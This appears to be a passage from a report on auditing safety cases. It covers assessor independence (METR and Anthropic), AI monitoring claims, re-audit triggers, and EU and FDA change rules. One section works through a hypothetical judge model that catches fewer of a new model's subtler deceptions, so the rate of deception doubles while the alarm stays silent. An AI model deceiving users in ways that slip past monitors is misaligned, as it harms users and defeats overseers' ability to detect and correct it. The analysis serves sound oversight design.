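Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. For example, evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions based on information it cannot publish. It also says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

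Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do this job. The essay is polemical, but several of its points are relevant to any assessor. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models. It has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has over it.

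These ties give METR reasons to keep a good relationship with Anthropic, but they don't show that it softened any particular finding. In its October and November reviews, which came after the essay, METR each time publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report or doubted a threshold. But it also agreed in both that the risk was low. Readers haven't yet seen what would happen if METR told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use.

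Limited staff restrict how many claims an organisation can check. Suppose an assessor needs two days to trace one claim to its data and question the people involved. Two assessors could cover 25 claims in five working weeks, but 240 would take them almost a year. A small organisation can therefore do good work on a sample and still miss serious problems elsewhere, so its report should state how it chose the sample.

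Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank regulator's authority. An assessor without legal powers can publish a finding, leave, or refuse to endorse a case, but cannot order a company to stop. Legal powers don't guarantee better judgement, as the NRC showed when it let Davis-Besse keep running.

A company can reduce some of these problems by appointing an assessor for a fixed term and paying the full fee regardless of the verdict. It can also give up its right to veto publication and keep only the right to redact specified kinds of secrets. The contract could require the company to explain publicly why it ended an assessment early. A regulator could go further by choosing the assessor and collecting the fee from the company.

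### Without an agreed standard

Assessors of AI developers have no widely accepted standard for adequate monitoring. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much of what AI companies now claim about loss of control, in which people could no longer stop or correct an AI system. The claims are too general to confirm or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

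For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence as well as check existing arguments. Cotra wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that scientists can form their own opinions and judge how well the investigators did. Companies could also learn from one another's methods. Cotra accepts that this has limits. For example, METR published a description of its methods for one investigation, but not its code or the instructions it gave to AI models.

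Monitoring needs both better evidence and clearer claims. A developer that says only "our monitoring is effective" gives an assessor little to test. It could instead claim that its monitors review 99% of internal sessions within a day and detect at least 80% of planted violations. An assessor could then count the sessions reviewed on time and plant some violations. If the monitors caught only 60 of 100 planted violations, the claim would fail, and the developer would have to show that other safeguards could make up the difference.

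Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers borrowed the idea of a safety case from older industries but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop the safety case throughout the design, use it to make decisions, and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Published work on AI safety cases concentrates on justifying deployment once the model exists. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of many design decisions, not simply because test aircraft did not crash.

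They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template for AI cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. This is a serious problem for a coverage audit, because auditors find unstated assumptions by questioning the reasoning steps. If a developer cites 50 failed attempts to make a model attack a network, the missing argument might assume that real attackers have neither better tools nor more time than the testers. That assumption has to be written down before anyone can monitor for better tools.

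Feakins and colleagues also criticise the suggestion that arguments about training and organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a highly capable and opaque model needs a safe organisation even more. Davis-Besse, where managers tolerated known leaks, supports their view. An AI developer's matrix should therefore have rows for matters such as whether staff report worrying behaviour and whether managers delay a release when a test fails.

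Feakins and colleagues argue that lessons from older industries still apply to new technology. They are answering the objection that AI developers can't design out dangerous behaviour the way engineers strengthen a turbine blade, so they have to rely more on testing the finished model. Developers can respond to a hazard by changing the training data, the training method or the model's design, and can record why they made each choice.

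The criticism applies less fully to Anthropic's August 2026 report than to the earlier templates. The report includes a claim about the training processes behind Anthropic's models, a description of monitoring during training, and a review process before internal deployment. An assessor can check whether these shaped the company's decisions by looking for a training run that it changed, delayed or stopped because of monitoring results.

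## Repeating the audit when the system or the argument changes

The assessor and the robotaxi company first agreed on which software, cities and version of the argument to examine. The findings apply only to that combination. If the company later installs a new pedestrian detector, parts of the matrix may be wrong even if every number on the dashboard looks normal.

Maintenance can make a system dangerous. Jaradat (2015), in *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts*, describes the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. British Rail staff had installed new signal wiring without properly terminating the old wires, and a signal failed. The staff did not fully understand why the wiring needed checking afterwards. The signalling system had no safety case. Jaradat suggests that one might have helped by explaining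 why the check was needed, though staff would still have had to read it and carry out the check.

British railway regulations from 1994 required operators to revise a safety case whenever its contents would otherwise become inaccurate or incomplete. Jaradat found that standards called for such revisions but gave little advice on how to make them. Ratiu and colleagues report that clause 14.6.2 of UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates, and that under prompt 14.6.2.2 they should consider updating the indicators when they analyse an update's effect on safety.

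### What should trigger a new audit

Changes other than software updates can also make a matrix wrong. The table uses the robotaxi's elements (A1 to A10) and metrics (M1 to M4).

| Change | Rows to recheck | Columns to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Software or model update | Elements whose evidence came from the old version, such as A1 | Metrics calculated from the software's output, such as M1 |
| New operating area | Elements about surroundings and people, such as A2, A8 and A9 | Metrics whose thresholds came from the old area |
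| Edited argument | The edited claims, those above them and those that support them | Metrics linked to any of these claims |
| Changed metric definition or logging | Every element the metric serves | The metric itself and any others that use the same log |
| New hazard | A new row, and the rows for safeguards against the hazard | All of them, to find any that would react |
| Relaxed operating practice | The weakened safeguard and every element that relies on it | The safeguard's metric, with its original definition |

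A relaxed practice is the easiest change to miss because nobody files a change request for it. The auditor can ask operations staff every month which steps they now skip or postpone, and compare the logs with the written procedures.

An approved update can also go unnoticed. The robotaxi's version check (M3), like the one Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose, flags only unapproved software, so it stays normal when the company approves a new detector, however much it differs from the old one. The approval process therefore has to include the audit.

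Temporary restrictions need the same care when they end. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend stating them at the top level of the safety case while they are in force. Lifting the robotaxi's 30 km/h limit would then require editing the argument, and that edit would prompt the auditor to ask whether the metric for pedestrian behaviour (A8) is ready.

### Following a change through the matrix

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set a minimum for the review after an alarm: every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger. A camera that drifts too fast, for example, could affect any subsystem that uses the camera, and the claims about those subsystems may be in different branches. The same reasoning works for planned changes if the auditor follows the links in both directions:

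1. List what has changed, including side effects such as a new log format.
2. Find every row whose element or evidence depends on a changed item, then the claims above it in the argument.
3. Find every metric calculated from a changed item.
4. Read down each of those columns to find the other rows it serves.
5. Repeat from the second step until no new rows or columns appear.

Suppose the robotaxi company installs a better pedestrian detector. The second step leads to the detector's performance (A1), approved software (A4) and sensor independence (A7), because the new detector may miss different pedestrians. It also leads to A8, since the car can compare predicted and actual paths only for pedestrians it has detected. The third step leads to M1, the rate of disagreement between camera and lidar. M1 also serves driving conditions (A2), so the fourth step adds that row. The update therefore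 affects five of the ten rows, with a combined weight of 72 out of 100.

M1 now needs a new threshold. With the old detector, camera and lidar each missed 100 pedestrians in 10,000 and disagreed about 198. If the camera's new detector misses only 50, and the misses are independent, they will disagree about 149. An alarm set 10% above the old figure would not go off until they disagreed about 218, when the camera would be missing about 120 pedestrians, 2.4 times as many as when the detector was new.

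### Stale links, orphaned metrics and broken data series

A link between a metric and an element is stale if either has changed since somebody last checked the link. To find stale links, the company can store the version of the element, the version of the metric and the date of the last check in each cell of the matrix. A query can then list every cell with an outdated version, but it will not find links that were wrong from the start.

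An orphaned metric is one whose claim no longer exists. If the company fits cameras that calibrate themselves and deletes the claim about scheduled calibration (A5), the workshop may keep recording calibration dates for years. The dashboard then shows a reassuring green light that has no bearing on safety. The auditor should retire the metric or link it to a claim about the new cameras, such as the claim that their self-calibration works.

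A data series breaks when the readings before and after a change are no longer comparable. The assessor found that the call log left out the first 12 seconds of each wait. If the company corrects this on 1 March 2027, recorded waits will be 12 seconds longer from that day, and a manager reading the chart could conclude that the staff had become slower. In this case, the company can simply add 12 seconds to every earlier entry.

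Engineers can run both detectors on the same week of recordings to see how far M1 shifts, then mark the break on the chart, since no fixed correction would work for the new detector. During the rollout they also need separate figures for each version, which UL 4600's note 9.1.4.6.3 on configurations makes possible. With half the fleet updated, the fleet would average about 174 disagreements in 10,000, which is normal for neither version.

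### How the taxiing aircraft drifted

The failover function of the aircraft that taxis by itself succeeded in 24 of 32 tests, a reliability of 0.75. After the operator relaxed the practice by letting the function act later, it succeeded in 6 of 10 operations, judged by the original requirement.

Denney and Pai combine the two sets of results with a Bayesian update, which here amounts to adding the counts:

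(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.714

The four failures also raise the estimated probability of obscured runway markings, the condition that calls for the failover function. The earlier estimate was equivalent to 10 occurrences in 200 operations, or 5%. The failures imply four more occurrences in ten more operations, which gives 14/210, or 6.7%.

Together, these revisions raise the estimated accident probability from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49. The risk category stays "Low", which could suggest that the later failover is acceptable. Delaying the emergency braking as well raises the ratio to about 15 and the risk above the approved level. Denney and Pai propose tracking the risk ratio over time, because a steady rise can reveal drift even while the category stays the same.

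The operator would have missed the first warning if it had redefined failure to match the later failover. Denney and Pai say that the metric "should not be modified" when the control is relaxed. If only one of the four failures also broke the relaxed rule, the dashboard would show 1 failure in 10, within the limit of 2, and the function's estimated reliability would rise to 33/42, or 0.786. I calculate from the published figures that the accident estimate would fall by about 10%, even though the aircraft were straying further from the centreline than before.

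If the operator wants to make the relaxed rule permanent, it should reassess the risk and seek approval. It can then add a second metric for the new rule under a different name and keep the original for comparison with the baseline.

The auditor can keep the definition without pooling all the data. The 32 tests concern a function that acted on time, so they are weak evidence about one that acts late. The ten later operations alone give a reliability of 0.6, which would put the accident estimate at about twice the baseline instead of 1.49 times. But with only ten operations, a function that still failed a quarter of the time would have a 22% chance of failing four or more times. The auditor should report both the pooled and separate estimates until there are more data.

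The threshold is also worth re-examining. Denney and Pai set it at 2 failures in 10 to require somewhat better performance than in the tests. A function that performed as it had in testing would cross it 47% of the time, so one violation is a reason to investigate but poor evidence of drift.

The consistency condition for arguments and indicators would not remove the need to repeat the audit, because it does not yet cover changes such as replacing a safeguard.

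### When a developer replaces an AI model

Updating an AI model can change what a metric means even if the metric's name and threshold stay the same. Suppose a judge model reads transcripts and flags deceptive answers, and an alarm goes off at 3 flags per 1,000 sessions. The old model deceives users in 2.5 sessions per 1,000, and the judge catches 80% of these. The new model deceives users in 5 sessions per 1,000, but its deceptions are subtler and the judge catches only 40%. Both models produce 2 flags per 1,000 sessions, so the alarm doesn't go off even though the rate of deception has doubled.

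Replacing the judge causes a similar problem. A stricter judge may raise the number of flags even if the monitored model hasn't changed, and a more lenient one may hide that the model has become worse. If the developer replaces the judge and the monitored model on the same day, it cannot tell which replacement changed the metric.

The developer can reduce this uncertainty by changing one model at a time and running the old and new judges side by side. Ordinary traffic provides little data for the comparison, since only about ten of 5,000 transcripts would be flagged. Planted violations are more informative. If a judge catches 80 of 100 violations written in the old model's style but only 40 of 100 in the new model's style, the developer knows that the old threshold no longer works. If another company supplies the judge, the developer should also record the exact version, because the supplier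 may change the model without changing its name.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories write a Model Report that justifies why the risks from a model are acceptable, and they have to update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Examples include:

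- changes in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance after further training or access to new tools
- changes in how people use it or build it into other systems
- serious incidents or near misses involving it or a similar model
- developments that cast doubt on earlier test results

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It does not have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as after a set amount of time or training compute.

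Signatories also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. Each update needs a changelog with the reasons for the changes, a version number and a date. Signatories review their risk management framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is cause.

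This is close to what a coverage audit needs, but the code's examples do not explicitly mention a change to a monitoring metric. Replacing a judge might count as a development that casts doubt on earlier results, or a developer might treat it as routine maintenance. The code lists less legible model reasoning as information that helps assess whether safeguards work, which suggests its drafters had this kind of problem in mind.

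Following the safety chapter is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

### US rules for planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to a medical device in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change that is consistent with an approved plan does not need the supplemental application it would otherwise require.

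FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) explains that the methods cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, manufacturers should assess the changes individually and cumulatively, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission.

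A separate draft guidance from 2024 covers medical devices more generally. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), it recommends a traceability table showing which parts of the method apply to each change. It also asks that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so that the plan does not permit unlimited changes.

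The robotaxi company could write a similar plan for its routine detector updates. For each type of update, the plan would list the tests to run, the rows and columns to recheck, and the results that would stop the release. An update that also changed how the car predicts pedestrians' paths would fall outside the plan and need its own analysis.

US law also guards against gradual drift in one respect. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the U.S. Code allows the new device to be compared only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. An auditor should likewise compare a system with its approved baseline, because each version may be only slightly worse than the last.

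The rules were still developing in late 2026. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reported in September that the general guidance remained a draft, while an international forum of regulators had issued final guidance for software. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI, including monitoring them after release. According to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), the agency's priorities for the following 12 months include drafting guidance on these devices and finalising its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life.

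### Full and partial audits

Repeating the whole audit after every change soon takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a row, auditing the 322 candidate rows for the Large Hadron Collider would take 54 hours. A company with a matrix of that size and two software updates a month would spend about 1,300 hours a year on full audits. If each update affected 30 rows, auditing only those rows would take 120 hours a year.

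Other safety work allows partial reassessment. UL 61800-5-2, a standard for electric motor drives, requires the assessment plan to include an impact analysis that determines which parts of the assessment to repeat after a modification. Jaradat similarly wants engineers to identify the affected and unaffected elements to avoid unnecessary rework.

A partial audit can miss interactions that the matrix does not record. Suppose the robotaxi's new detector stops for more harmless objects. Passengers press the help button more often, and calls to remote staff rise from 90 to 135 an hour. With 12 staff and an average call of four minutes, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 1% of callers wait more than 20 seconds before the update and about 21% after it. The assumption about answering time (A9) has become false, but the matrix has no link from the detector to the call centre.

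Such omissions add up. If each partial audit has a 10% chance of missing an affected element, 12 audits have a 72% chance of missing at least one. Similarly, four changes that each raise the risk by 20% would roughly double it, although each might look acceptable by itself.

Full audits can find these problems, but only if the auditor extracts the elements again. An auditor who starts from the old matrix will probably copy its omissions. Changes made after a full audit also go unexamined until the next one, so full audits work best alongside partial ones.

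### A rule for combining them

A company with a large safety case could adopt the following rule. The figures are starting points, and experience may justify others.

1. Carry out a partial audit before every deliberate change goes live, starting with the most critical rows. If an urgent repair cannot wait, finish the audit within a week.
2. Add 20 randomly chosen rows that the change should not have affected. If 10% of such rows are out of date, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. When it does, widen the audit.
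3. Recalculate the risk with all the changes since approval and compare it with the approved baseline. If it has risen by more than a quarter, carry out a full audit.
4. Carry out a full audit every 12 months regardless, and sooner after a new hazard, a move into a very different operating area or the replacement of a central AI model.
5. Give the full audit to someone who did not do the partial ones. If more than 5% of the rows turn out to be wrong, halve the time until the next one.

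In the taxiing example, the third step would have triggered a full audit after the first relaxation (when the ratio was 1.49), before the operator delayed the emergency braking. This step will also trigger some unnecessary audits, because it may be based on as few as ten operations.

One full audit of the collider's 322 rows and 24 partial audits of 50 rows each would take about 254 hours a year. The robotaxi company has only a dozen rows, including those for braking delay and wrong answers from remote staff. It can recheck them all in about two hours, so it doesn't need partial audits.
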